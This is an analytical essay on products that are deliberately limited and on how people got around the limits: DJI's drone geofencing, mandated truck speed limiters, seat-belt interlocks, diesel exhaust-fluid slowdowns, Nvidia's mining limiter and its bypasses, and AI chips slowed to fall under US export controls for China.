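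This was a nuisance for police forces, surveyors and other professionals who already had official permission but also had to ask a private company. Some pilots preferred to bypass the no-fly zones, and a Russian company, Coptersafe, sold modifications that removed them. But most of the people DJI wanted to stop had not checked the rules and were unlikely to buy a modification.

In January 2024 DJI began replacing the no-fly zones with warnings that pilots can dismiss. It started with the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France, and added Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg in June. The United States followed on 13 January 2025, and the remaining EU countries were due to follow the same month. American pilots now see the official map from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead of DJI's. They had to tap "Update" in the app to get it, so drones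 whose owners ignored the message presumably kept their old no-fly zones for a while.

DJI gave two main reasons for dropping geofencing. One was that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, so the operator should decide whether to fly. The other was that the authorities had introduced their own measures since 2013. They now publish maps of restricted airspace, and many drones have to use Remote ID, a radio broadcast of the drone's identity and location that helps the police find the pilot. The FAA confirmed that it had never required geofencing, so DJI didn't need permission to drop it.

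Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the change, arguing that geofencing had done a lot for aviation safety. He worried most about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Four days before the American change took effect, a small drone punched a hole in the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The accident shows how much damage one careless pilot can cause, but it isn't evidence of what removing the old system did, because that system was still running. A working no-fly zone would stop such a drone from taking off, whereas Remote ID would at best help the police find the pilot afterwards.

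Competition does not explain well why DJI dropped its compulsory no-fly zones when it did. By most estimates DJI sold well over half of the world's consumer drones, and it had kept the zones for years while its rival Autel advertised drones without them. Complaints from professional customers may have gradually persuaded the company, but nothing obvious changed in the market in early 2024. In January 2025 DJI also had a reason to look responsible, because Congress had just ordered a security review that could lead to a ban on US sales of its new models.

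Remote ID fits the dates better, though not everywhere. EU rules began requiring it for many drones in January 2024, the month of DJI's first changes, and the FAA began enforcing its own rule that March. But the United Kingdom did not require Remote ID until 2026, two years after DJI removed the no-fly zones there. The spread of official rules and maps explains the British case better. DJI says the first European countries to switch were ones whose maps met the existing technical standards. EU rules also require many new drones to warn their pilots about restricted airspace, but don't require the drones to stay out of it.

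Once those maps existed, DJI was paying to maintain its own zones and handle unlock requests, and it risked blame whenever it blocked a lawful flight or failed to block a dangerous one. The official rules let it hand that responsibility to the pilot. This explanation relies heavily on DJI's own account, and the company had an obvious interest in presenting the change as cooperation with regulators. DJI has also described geofencing as a tool for education rather than enforcement, but the old system stopped even pilots who didn't read its warnings.

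## Speed limiters required by law

DJI could drop its no-fly zones without anyone's permission, and a vehicle maker that had capped speeds voluntarily could drop its cap the same way. A legal requirement takes that choice away from every competitor at once. If one haulage company holds its lorries to 90 km/h while its rivals drive at 100, its 900-kilometre trips take ten hours instead of nine, and customers in a hurry go elsewhere. If the law holds every lorry to 90, no rival can offer the nine-hour trip, so the company loses much less by keeping the limit.

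Drivers still have a reason to cheat under a legal mandate. A driver who secretly sets his limiter to 100 km/h while everyone else keeps to 90 gains the full hour. When someone breaks a voluntary agreement, rivals can punish him by abandoning the limit too, but under a mandate the police have to catch him. How well the mandate works therefore depends heavily on how easily police can detect an altered limiter.

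Early limiters were mechanical governors. The engine spun a pair of weights, which swung outwards as it sped up and began to close the throttle. In a modern truck, the engine's computer calculates the road speed and cuts back the fuel when the truck reaches a set speed. *Evaluation of Ontario's Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks* (Plonka, Byrne and colleagues, 2018) reports that this has been standard in electronically controlled truck engines since the early 1990s, so most owners can obey a mandate by changing a setting. Neither kind of limiter works the brakes, so a heavy vehicle can still exceed the limit downhill.

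### Cincinnati's vote on governors

In 1923 Cincinnati voted on whether to require cars to have governors that would shut off the engine at 25 mph. Each governor would have carried a police seal to discourage tampering. The city had limited cars to 8 mph in its business district and 15 mph in residential areas since 1917, but drivers generally ignored these limits, and cars were killing about a hundred people a year there. *Street Rivals* (Norton 2007) reports that 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for the requirement.

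The ordinance lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. It received only a third as many votes as its supporters had collected signatures. Norton told Dukes, in *The Modern Moloch*, that he couldn't be sure all the signatures came from real people.

Norton describes a massive campaign by a frightened car industry. The opponents raised $7,365.50 from about 2,200 donors, while a single businessman supplied the supporters' entire budget of $1,392.66. Money probably doesn't explain a defeat this heavy, because the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council also opposed the ordinance. Opponents argued that it would build "a wall around the city", since visitors would need governors too. Cincinnati's merchants had reason to fear losing customers to shops in other cities, where no such rule would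 apply.

The idea had more support among American police chiefs, who would have enforced it. In a 1926 survey, 318 favoured governors and 161 opposed them. The chiefs who suggested a speed wanted about 35 mph on average.

### The European limiters

In February 1992, the European Community adopted a directive requiring speed limiters on heavy lorries and buses. According to its preamble, a lorry powerful enough to climb hills can go faster on level roads than its brakes and tyres are fit for. The rules took effect in 1995, according to Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Speed Limitation Devices*. They limit lorries over 12 tonnes to 90 km/h and buses over 10 tonnes to 100 km/h. A second directive, in 2002, extended the requirement to goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes and to smaller buses, starting in 2006.

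The European Commission's *Verslag van de Commissie aan het Europees Parlement en de Raad* explains that lawmakers started with the heaviest vehicles because these did the most international work. Hauliers from different countries compete for that work, so a country that limited only its own lorries would have lost business to its neighbours. The limiters also had little effect on how fast drivers could legally go, since Germany, for example, limits heavy lorries to 80 km/h on the autobahn and France limits them to 90 km/h on motorways.

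According to the preamble to the second directive, limiters on the heaviest vehicles have had "a positive effect on the improvement of road safety". The preamble gives no figures, and lawmakers were using it to argue for extending the requirement. The effect is hard to isolate because the rule covered a whole continent, leaving few heavy lorries without limiters for comparison.

European inspectors can detect tampering with a limiter by checking the tachograph, a device that records speed and driving hours. Most heavy lorries must carry one, so an altered limiter can leave evidence even if nobody sees the lorry speeding. The United Kingdom also required tamper-proof limiters on new vehicles and barred lorries and buses with limiters from the outside lanes of motorways, according to Plonka and colleagues. The European limit has lasted more than thirty years, and the main change has been to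 cover more vehicles.

### Ontario's 105 km/h rule

Ontario and Quebec began requiring limiters set to 105 km/h (65 mph) on 1 January 2009. Ontario's law covers most trucks built after 1994 that weigh more than about 11.8 tonnes fully loaded, including trucks from outside the province. Its main supporters were two trucking associations, according to Transport Canada.

Plonka and colleagues, who worked for Ontario's transport ministry, compared police reports from 2006–08 with reports from 2010–12. They left out 2009 because the police spent its first six months educating drivers and laid no charges. Among truckers at fault in a collision, they measured the share who were at fault because of speeding, which partly corrects for changes in how much people were driving. Drivers of other vehicles served as the comparison group.

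| At fault for speeding, out of all at fault | 2006–08 | 2010–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Truckers, 100 km/h roads | 46 of 4,320 (1.1%) | 11 of 3,817 (0.3%) |
| Other drivers, 100 km/h roads | 1,544 of 41,928 (3.7%) | 1,117 of 43,694 (2.6%) |
| Truckers, 80 km/h roads | 29 of 2,118 (1.4%) | 9 of 1,599 (0.6%) |
| Other drivers, 80 km/h roads | 1,564 of 57,273 (2.7%) | 1,137 of 47,949 (2.4%) |

The share for truckers on 100 km/h roads fell by 73%, and the share for other drivers by 30%. The difference is statistically significant but based on few cases. If the truckers' share had fallen only as much as everyone else's, about 28 of them would have been at fault for speeding in the second period. The actual number was 11, so the limiters may have prevented about 17 cases of any severity in three years.

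The results from 80 km/h roads complicate this. A truck limited to 105 km/h can still go well over 80 km/h, yet speeding cases among truckers also fell steeply on these roads, although the drop was just short of statistical significance. Plonka and colleagues take this as a sign that truckers were not making up lost time on slower roads. It could also mean that something else, such as better-run fleets, was making truckers slow down everywhere, in which case the limiters explain less of the overall decline.

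Tampering is fairly easy. A driver can enter a false tyre size, which makes the computer underestimate the truck's speed while the official setting still reads 105. According to Transport Canada, an operator with the right tools, which cost $1,000 to $2,000, can change the setting itself in five to ten minutes. By the break-even formula for a bypass, buying the tools makes more sense for a fleet or a workshop than for a driver with one truck, though he may be able to borrow them.

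From August 2014 to August 2015, officers with laser speed guns stopped 496 Ontario and Quebec truckers for speeding and tried to read their engine computers. The computer showed a limit of 105 km/h in 239 trucks and a higher limit in 113. Another 138 gave no reading, which may also indicate tampering, and six drivers refused the check.

Plonka and colleagues conclude that the 239 drivers were deliberately defying the law, but some may have been innocent, because a correctly limited truck can exceed 105 km/h downhill. The law allows for this by presuming that a truck has no working limiter only if it is travelling at 115 km/h or faster. More than half of the 239 were driving at between 110 and 114 km/h, which could mean that they were going downhill or that they knew the threshold and stayed below it.

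Bypasses weakened this limit, but most truckers seem to have kept to it. In a survey of 1,139 trucks on Ontario's main highways in the winter of 2015–16, 20.5% were travelling above 105 km/h, compared with 92% of large buses, which didn't need a limiter. The survey didn't use a representative sample, and bus drivers have different schedules, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

### The American proposal

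In 2006 the American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents many large fleets, and others asked the US government to limit heavy trucks to 68 mph, as FleetOwner recounts. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) did not propose a rule until September 2016, when they asked for comments on limits from 60 to 68 mph for vehicles over 26,000 pounds. They estimated that limiters set at 65 mph would save 63 to 214 lives and $848 million in fuel and emissions a year. They estimated annual costs of $209 million to $1.56 billion, depending on the speed they chose.

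FMCSA and NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 24 July 2025, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025). When FMCSA tried to revive the idea in 2022, it received more than 15,000 comments that included objections and about 300 that offered some support. The imbalance shows that opponents were much better organised, or angrier, than supporters, though people who write to a regulator are not a random sample.

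Many large fleets already limited their trucks' speed to save fuel and make crashes less severe. A mandate would cost such a fleet little and would slow down its smaller rivals. Owner-drivers thought it would hurt them and help the large fleets. The law limits how many hours a trucker may drive in a day, and employers have usually paid by the mile. A driver who does 68 mph instead of 75 for ten hours covers 70 fewer miles, which would cost him $42 a day at 60 cents a mile. FMCSA and NHTSA accepted that the rule could reduce the profits of small owner-operators. However, the parcel company UPS, despite its size, was among those who worried that limiters would make roads less safe.

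The worry is that if trucks travel more slowly than cars, cars will come up behind them more often and run into them or take risks to pass. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, an American group, also backed a court challenge to Ontario's law on these grounds. The challenger, Gene Michaud, was a trucker charged for setting his limiter to 109.4 km/h. A justice of the peace acquitted him in 2012, agreeing that the law endangered him, but a higher court reversed the decision the next year. The challenge ended in 2016, when Canada's Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

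The available evidence gives this argument little support. Plonka and colleagues found that 10.0% of the trucks in collisions had been hit from behind before Ontario's law, and 10.5% afterwards. The share rose more among other vehicles, from 18.6% to 21.3%. Two American studies they review, from 2002 and 2009, found no consistent harm from setting lower speed limits for trucks than for cars. But Ontario's limiters allowed trucks to go slightly faster than the 100 km/h speed limit for cars. In an American state where cars may do 80 mph, a truck limited to 65 would be 15 mph slower than cars driving at the limit, so the Ontario result may not apply there.

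FMCSA and NHTSA relied heavily on such gaps in the evidence when they withdrew the proposal. They had estimated how much limiters would reduce the severity of crashes, but not how many crashes limiters would prevent or cause. They doubted that results from other countries applied to American drivers and trucks, and expected automatic emergency braking to prevent some of the same crashes. They also objected that a federal limit would override state speed limits, which were above 68 mph on some roads in more than half the states.

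Some of these uncertainties are real, but the agencies had nine years to reduce them. The withdrawal also served the administration's deregulation programme, and the notice cites two executive orders on deregulation. Owners can still choose whether to use the limiters already in their trucks, so large fleets can keep their limits and owner-drivers can leave theirs off.

### The car that wouldn't start

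From August 1973, NHTSA required every new 1974-model car to have an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had put on their seat belts. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that the regulator wanted a stopgap because airbags and automatic belts were taking longer than planned. Earlier cars had a buzzer, which owners silenced by tying a knot in the belt or leaving it fastened behind them.

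The interlock raised belt use at first. In a study of six metropolitan areas, 59% of drivers in 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer and a warning light. In another study of 19 cities, the figures were 67% and 28%. Belt use then declined as owners disconnected the device.

With a seat-belt interlock, a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop a car from starting. A North Carolina company sold a device to defeat the interlock, the Belt-Mate, which cost $4.98 by mail and needed no wiring. After one recipient of the company's letter complained to his congressman, Schneider (1974), in *FMVSS Interpretation*, replied for NHTSA that the agency found such devices "reprehensible" but that its authority over a car ended with the first sale. NHTSA therefore had no power over a car owner who disabled his interlock, whereas Ontario can fine a trucker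 who alters his speed limiter.

Congress received many complaints. President Ford signed a law on 27 October 1974 that banned NHTSA from requiring interlocks, according to *Doing some research seatbelt interlock*, a forum post that reproduces what seems to be a letter from the regulator. The mandate had lasted about fourteen months. The interlock inconvenienced millions of voters every time they started their cars, and no industry wanted to keep it. Truck limiters affect a much smaller group, and many of the largest companies in that group support them.

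The law also banned continuous buzzers, so NHTSA switched to a reminder that lasted four to eight seconds. A test on rental cars found that 13.1% of drivers wore belts with the reminder and 12.8% without it. State laws and fines were much more effective, and belt use had reached 75% by the early 2000s. Insurance Journal's *Car Makers Offered Relaxed Regulation for Installing Ignition Lock* (2013) reports that in 2012 Congress allowed NHTSA to consider giving carmakers credit for installing interlocks voluntarily.

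The EU has been more cautious with ordinary drivers than it was with hauliers. Since July 2024, every new car sold there has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which finds the local speed limit with a camera, a digital map or both. If drivers exceed the limit, the system warns them or reduces the car's power. They can override it by pressing harder on the accelerator, or switch it off until they next start the car. Drivers don't need a device like the Belt-Mate to get around the system, but it also can't stop a driver who is determined to speed.

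### Easing the diesel slowdown

The American rule that slows a diesel truck when its exhaust fluid runs out or the fluid system fails also lost support because of how it affected users. Truckers could plan around a constant 65 mph limit, but not around a sensor fault mid-delivery. Under the August 2025 guidance, a truck without fluid first loses 15% of its engine's torque and later 30%, according to Transport Topics' *EPA to Curb DEF Shutdowns in New and Existing Trucks*. A 25 mph cap follows only after thousands of miles.

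Daimler's North American truck business began updating about 330,000 existing trucks to the new schedule in February 2026 (Lockridge, 2026, *DTNA Software Update Gives Truckers More Time Before DEF Derates Take Effect*). In March the EPA (2026) also dropped its requirement for exhaust-fluid sensors, whose failures had caused many of the complaints.

Eight environmental groups oppose the agency's July proposal to end the slowdown for new engines. They argue in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that owners would then have little reason to refill the fluid tank or repair the system. A truck without fluid can emit up to 100 times as much nitrogen oxide. The groups calculate that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without fluid, total emissions from heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 would rise by as much as 38%, and the extra pollution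 would cause 16,200 to 37,300 early deaths.

The 2% is an assumption, and the groups also modelled 20%. Nobody knows how many owners would leave the tank empty if the only consequence were a warning light, but those who did would save the cost of the fluid. The groups complain that the EPA did not estimate the extra emissions. Fleets were still waiting for the final rule in mid-November 2026, according to *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026).

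## The mining limiter on Nvidia graphics cards

In 2021 Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the graphics cards in gaming PCs, wanted its new cards to run games at full speed but slow down when their owners mined Ethereum, then the second most valuable cryptocurrency. The limiter therefore had to recognise what a card was doing, which is harder than limiting a truck, where the computer only has to measure speed.

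### Why miners wanted gamers' cards

Ethereum rewarded miners, people whose computers helped confirm its transactions. They raced to solve a puzzle by guessing, and the winner received new coins. A new race began about every 13 seconds. A miner's chance of winning depended on their hash rate, the number of guesses their computers made per second. Each guess required reading scattered parts of a table of several gigabytes, so mining needed fast memory. Graphics cards have fast memory, which is why they suited Ethereum so well, as Peddie explains in *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*. Bitcoin miners had moved to specialised chips years earlier.

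In early 2021 one RTX 3090, Nvidia's best gaming card, could earn a miner about $15 a day, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021). Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes before the cards reached the shops. Peddie estimates that miners and speculators took about 700,000 cards in the first quarter of 2021, or 25% of the total. The estimate is rough because it assumes miners and speculators bought every card above the number that PC sales would normally explain.

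Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, gives a simple formula for the most a miner would pay for a card:

C = a × H × E × T

Here H is the card's hash rate, a is the number of coins it earns per day for each unit of hash rate, E is the price of a coin and T is the number of days the miner expects to mine. The formula leaves out electricity and the card's resale value. In the summer of 2021, new RTX 3080 cards, launched at $699, resold for $1,661 on average. The RTX 3060 Ti, launched at $399, resold for $1,027. Wilson found that the prices of these two models rose and fell with Ethereum's, as they would if miners were setting them.

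### Why Nvidia slowed its own cards

Nvidia announced the limiter on 18 February 2021 as a way to get cards to gamers (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The company also had commercial reasons. The SEC, the US financial regulator, found that mining had contributed significantly to the growth of Nvidia's gaming sales during an earlier boom, in the company's 2018 financial year. When that boom ended, miners sold their used cards to gamers, which hurt sales of new ones.

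Along with the limiter, Nvidia announced the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a card it could price separately. The CMP had no video output, so miners could not resell it to gamers. In a statement quoted by Blockworks, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "We reduced the performance of our GPU on purpose," and explained that miners could buy a CMP instead.

The slowed gaming card was a damaged good that fitted McAfee's condition almost perfectly. Miners would pay the most for a card, and the limiter removed about half of its value to them but none of its value to gamers.

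Nvidia lost very few sales to the limiter at first, because it could sell every card it made. Its rival AMD put no limiter on its cards, saying that miners were customers too, but those cards were also scarce. Nvidia therefore faced little competitive pressure while the shortage lasted.

### How the limiter worked

Nvidia explained the design only in outline. When the driver, the software a computer uses to control its graphics card, detected specific features of Ethereum's algorithm, it cut the hash rate by about half. A reader commenting on Smith and Cutress's article suggested that the pattern of memory reads would reveal mining. On the first RTX 3060 cards, mining began at about 40 million guesses a second and then slowed, so the driver may have needed some time to detect it.

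Because owners can replace a driver, Nvidia also protected the limiter in the card itself. The card's firmware and main chip performed what Nvidia called a "secure handshake" with the driver and checked its cryptographic signature, so that owners could not simply edit the limiter out. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, Nvidia first said that the software "cannot be hacked", then reworded this to say that users could not remove the limiter from the driver.

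Nvidia did not add the limiter to cards it had already sold. Smith and Cutress point out that it had little choice, because miners could keep using the old drivers.

### From the first limiter to the full bypass

The table gives hash rates in millions of guesses a second. The last row is for Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm.

| Date | Event | Card | Before | After |
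|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | First limiter | RTX 3060 | about 50 | about 25 |
| March 2021 | Nvidia's accidental driver | RTX 3060 | about 25 | close to 50 |
| May 2021 | Revised card | RTX 3060 | 40, then slowing | 21 from the start |
| August 2021 | Partial bypass | RTX 3060 Ti | 30 | 40.5 |
| May 2022 | Full bypass | RTX 3080 Ti | 85–88 | 117 |
| October 2022 | Nvidia removes the limiter | RTX 3080 Ti | 75 | 103 |

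Nvidia was the first to break the limiter. Less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, the company released a test driver for developers that contained internal code to switch the limiter off. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the signature check did not block the driver because it was a genuine Nvidia product. Casas reports that it let the card mine at close to full speed. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating and did not expire. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while most large mining operations used Linux.

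In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* said the boxes would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Nvidia also revised the RTX 3060 and gave it a new device ID, the code a driver uses to identify the card. In tests reported in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti, 3060 LHR Tested in Cryptomining Workloads* (2021), the revised card mined slowly from the start and ran games as well as before. By that summer, LHR cards made up over 80% of Nvidia's shipments of that generation of gaming cards, according to Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript*.

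The revised limiter held for less than three months. Liu reports in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter, Restores 70% Performance* that in August the developer of NBMiner, a popular mining program, found a way to restore about 70% of full speed. Some miners also used the rest of a card's capacity by mining a second currency at the same time. Others downloaded supposed unlocking tools that turned out to be malware.

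In late February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ said it had stolen more than a terabyte of Nvidia's data, including source code for drivers and firmware. In a message reproduced by Sophos, it threatened to publish part of this unless Nvidia removed the limiter from all its cards of that generation. On 1 March the group demanded instead that Nvidia make its drivers open source, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022). Nvidia kept the limiter.

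NiceHash, a mining software company, released the full bypass in May 2022. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports a test that confirmed it. In that test, the card was already running at well over half its full speed before the unlock, so a partial bypass was probably already in place. NiceHash didn't reveal its method, and there is no public evidence that the stolen data helped. The program did not at first work on two newer models with a third version of the limiter, but AleksandarK's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* reports that NiceHash later restored 90% of their speed.

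Miners stood to gain a lot from bypassing the limiter. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day in profit in March 2021. Halving its speed would have cost a miner at least $2.50 a day, because income would have halved while the electricity bill fell by less than half. Across 100,000 cards, this comes to at least $250,000 a day.

### Why Nvidia removed the limiter

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining, in a long-planned change known as the Merge. Owners of the currency now confirm transactions by putting up coins as a deposit, which takes very little computing. On 12 October Nvidia released a driver without the limiter. Nvidia advertised the driver as supporting a new card and speeding up some games (Burnes, 2022, *GeForce RTX 4090 Game Ready Driver*). The release notes did not mention the limiter, and a card owner on Reddit discovered that it was gone.

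Nvidia gave no reason for removing the limiter. It had kept the limiter in its drivers for five months after NiceHash published its full bypass, so the bypass alone may not explain the removal. But the bypass did leave Nvidia with less to lose by removing the limiter.

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) called the removal a "last-ditch effort" to clear unsold cards. Nvidia had a motive, since its gaming revenue had fallen by 44% in a single quarter, to $2.04 billion, according to FXStreet's *Nvidia cites limited visibility into crypto mining's impact on Q2 results* (2022). But if Nvidia had wanted to attract miners, it would have done better to lift the limit before the Merge and announce the change.

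By October there were also few miners left to attract. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues found in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023) that at least 41% of Ethereum's mining power briefly moved to other currencies, but only about 12% was still there five months later. Earnings for the same amount of computing had fallen by about 88%. PC Gamer calculated in *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) that a card mining Ethereum Classic would need a hash rate of about 600 million hashes per second to break even, nearly six times what the magazine measured on an unrestricted RTX 3080 Ti.

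The end of Ethereum mining is the best explanation for the limiter's removal, because it came less than four weeks before the new driver and left the limiter with almost no purpose. Keeping the limiter would still have had drawbacks. A reader commenting on *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* (Shilov, 2022) noted that Nvidia no longer had to maintain the code or worry that it might slow down other programs by mistake.

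### Whether gamers got more cards

Wilson's formula suggests that even if nobody had bypassed the limiter, miners could have outbid gamers who were only willing to pay the launch price. Halving the hash rate halves the most a miner would pay, from $1,661 to about $830 for the RTX 3080 and from $1,027 to about $513 for the RTX 3060 Ti. Both are still above the launch prices of $699 and $399. At 70% of full speed, miners would have paid up to about $1,160 for the 3080 and $720 for the 3060 Ti.

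The limiter may have lowered prices on eBay by a few per cent. Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) includes figures from early June 2021, just after LHR versions of three existing models went on sale. Average prices for those models had fallen by 8.5% to 12.6% since mid-May, while the price of the RTX 3090, which had no limiter, had fallen by 4.4%. Price changes for AMD's unrestricted cards ranged from a rise of 1.3% to a fall of 8.1%. The effect is uncertain because mining was becoming less profitable at the time and Nvidia had just launched two new cards. The three models still cost between 2.6 and 3.1 times their official prices.

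The limiter changed which cards miners preferred. TechSpot (2021) reported in August that cards with the limiter were less desirable for mining than unrestricted ones, even though miners could partly bypass it. TechRadar's *Super rare GeForce RTX 3080 GPUs are still being snapped up* describes miners using a collector's edition of the RTX 3080 that sold for $2,300 or more. They probably chose it because Nvidia had made it before introducing the limiter.

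AMD's cards were another substitute. Klotz (2021), in *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner*, calculated that AMD's new RX 6600 XT would pay for itself in 248 days, compared with nearly 290 for a partly unlocked RTX 3060 Ti. A miner who switched to AMD left an Nvidia card for somebody else, but took an AMD card that a gamer might have bought.

Few miners chose the CMP. Nvidia expected to sell $400 million worth in the quarter that ended around the start of August 2021 but sold $266 million. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*, sales fell to $105 million and $24 million in the next two quarters. The cards had no resale value to gamers, and they used more electricity than gaming cards for the same work. The fastest of the first four models drew 320 watts and mined more slowly than an RTX 3080 drawing 224. Miners were also expecting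 the Merge, so the bypass was probably not the only reason for the fall.

Nobody seems to have measured how many cards the limiter kept from miners, and Nvidia said it had "limited visibility" into miners' purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* gives an estimate that miners bought about 10% of all graphics processors between late 2020 and March 2022. The estimate does not separate the months before the limiter from the months after it.

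Card prices fell only when mining became less profitable. They were just returning to their official levels when the full bypass appeared in May 2022, according to *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* (Mann, 2022). A month later, as cryptocurrencies crashed, Fortune (2022) reported that miners might be selling their spare cards. Prices were therefore close to normal after the limiter failed, though they had been far above normal while it worked.

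### The difficulty of recognising one use

When Nvidia announced the limiter, a commenter on Smith and Cutress's article compared it with Intel's successful restrictions on overclocking (running a processor faster than its rated speed). Another commenter, Billy Tallis, replied that a chip can easily measure its own speed, but that detecting what a program is for is "an entirely different kind of problem", which he compared to building an antivirus program into the driver. However strong the lock was, Nvidia could still have trouble deciding when to apply it.

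Ethereum was a fairly easy target for such a program. Every miner had to do the same calculation, or the rest of the network would reject the result. Changing it would have required much of the network to switch together, so miners could not disguise their work as freely as the author of a virus can. Some proposals would have chips recognise AI training, which would be easier to disguise because a developer can arrange the calculations in many ways without anyone else's agreement.

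Nvidia's detector slowed the mining of Ethereum and some closely related currencies, but PC Gamer found that others could be mined at full speed. Nvidia could have looked for a broader range of calculations, but that would have risked slowing scientific software, video tools or other programs that use a graphics card for computing. Tallis expected few complaints because such programs were still uncommon on gaming cards. Slowing them by mistake would matter much more on chips that customers buy mainly for computing.

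Updates were also of limited use against miners. Gamers install new drivers because they make new games run better, but a miner whose software works has no reason to update. Nvidia could therefore get an improved detector to these miners only by building it into new cards.

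## AI chips slowed for export to China

Nvidia slowed its gaming cards by choice, but it built slower versions of its AI chips because of US export controls. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 Nvidia has needed a licence to sell its fastest chips to Chinese customers, and it has repeatedly designed weaker chips that fell just outside the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the successor to the agency that ran the encryption controls, says the chip controls aim to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance.

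### What the rules measure

Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model in small steps until its answers improve. A large model needs far more arithmetic than one chip can do in a reasonable time, so developers split the work among thousands. Each chip does its share of a step and then exchanges results with the others. US rules have therefore limited both how fast a chip calculates and how fast its links carry data to other chips.

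Suppose a step takes ten seconds on full-speed chips, eight for arithmetic and two for communication. If the links run at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, communication takes 4.5 seconds and the whole step 12.5, a quarter longer. But if programmers can get the chips to exchange one batch of results while calculating the next, the 4.5 seconds of communication fit within the eight of arithmetic, and the slower links add no time. Slow arithmetic is much harder to work around. On chips that calculate at 15% of full speed, the eight seconds become 53.

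The US government rates a chip's arithmetic performance by its "total processing performance", or TPP, which is the maximum number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the score is about the same for both. Since October 2023, exporting a data-centre chip to China has required a licence if the chip's TPP is 4,800 or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that a chip reaches that score with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

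Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, and the H20, which it later designed for China, score as follows:

H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H100 scores more than three times the threshold, and the H20 scores about half of it. The rule doesn't count the doubled rate that Nvidia also advertises for the H100, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros.

| Chip | 16-bit operations (trillions a second) | Links (gigabytes a second) | TPP | Sale to China |
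|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 4,992 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 4,992 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 15,824 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 15,824 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 2,368 | Free until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 989 | 900 | 15,824 | Licence needed, but easier to get from January 2026 |

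### From slow links to slow arithmetic

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 for arithmetic speed and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 slightly exceeded the first limit and exactly met the second. As with the old rule for GPS receivers, a product under either limit was exempt. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, an A100 with slower links, and in 2023 it slowed the H100's links to make the H800. Nvidia could have slowed the arithmetic instead, but its customers would have lost much more.

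A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its new rule dropped link speed as a criterion, according to the National Law Review, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences based on their computing performance alone.

The new rule also dealt with another possible workaround, buying many small chips that together equal one restricted chip. It added a test of "performance density", a chip's TPP divided by the area of its circuits in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. For chips below the licence thresholds, a second tier required exporters to notify the government before selling to China. This tier covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density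 of at least 3.2.

The H20 is within all these limits. Its score of 2,368 is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Dividing that score by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's, gives a density of 2.9.

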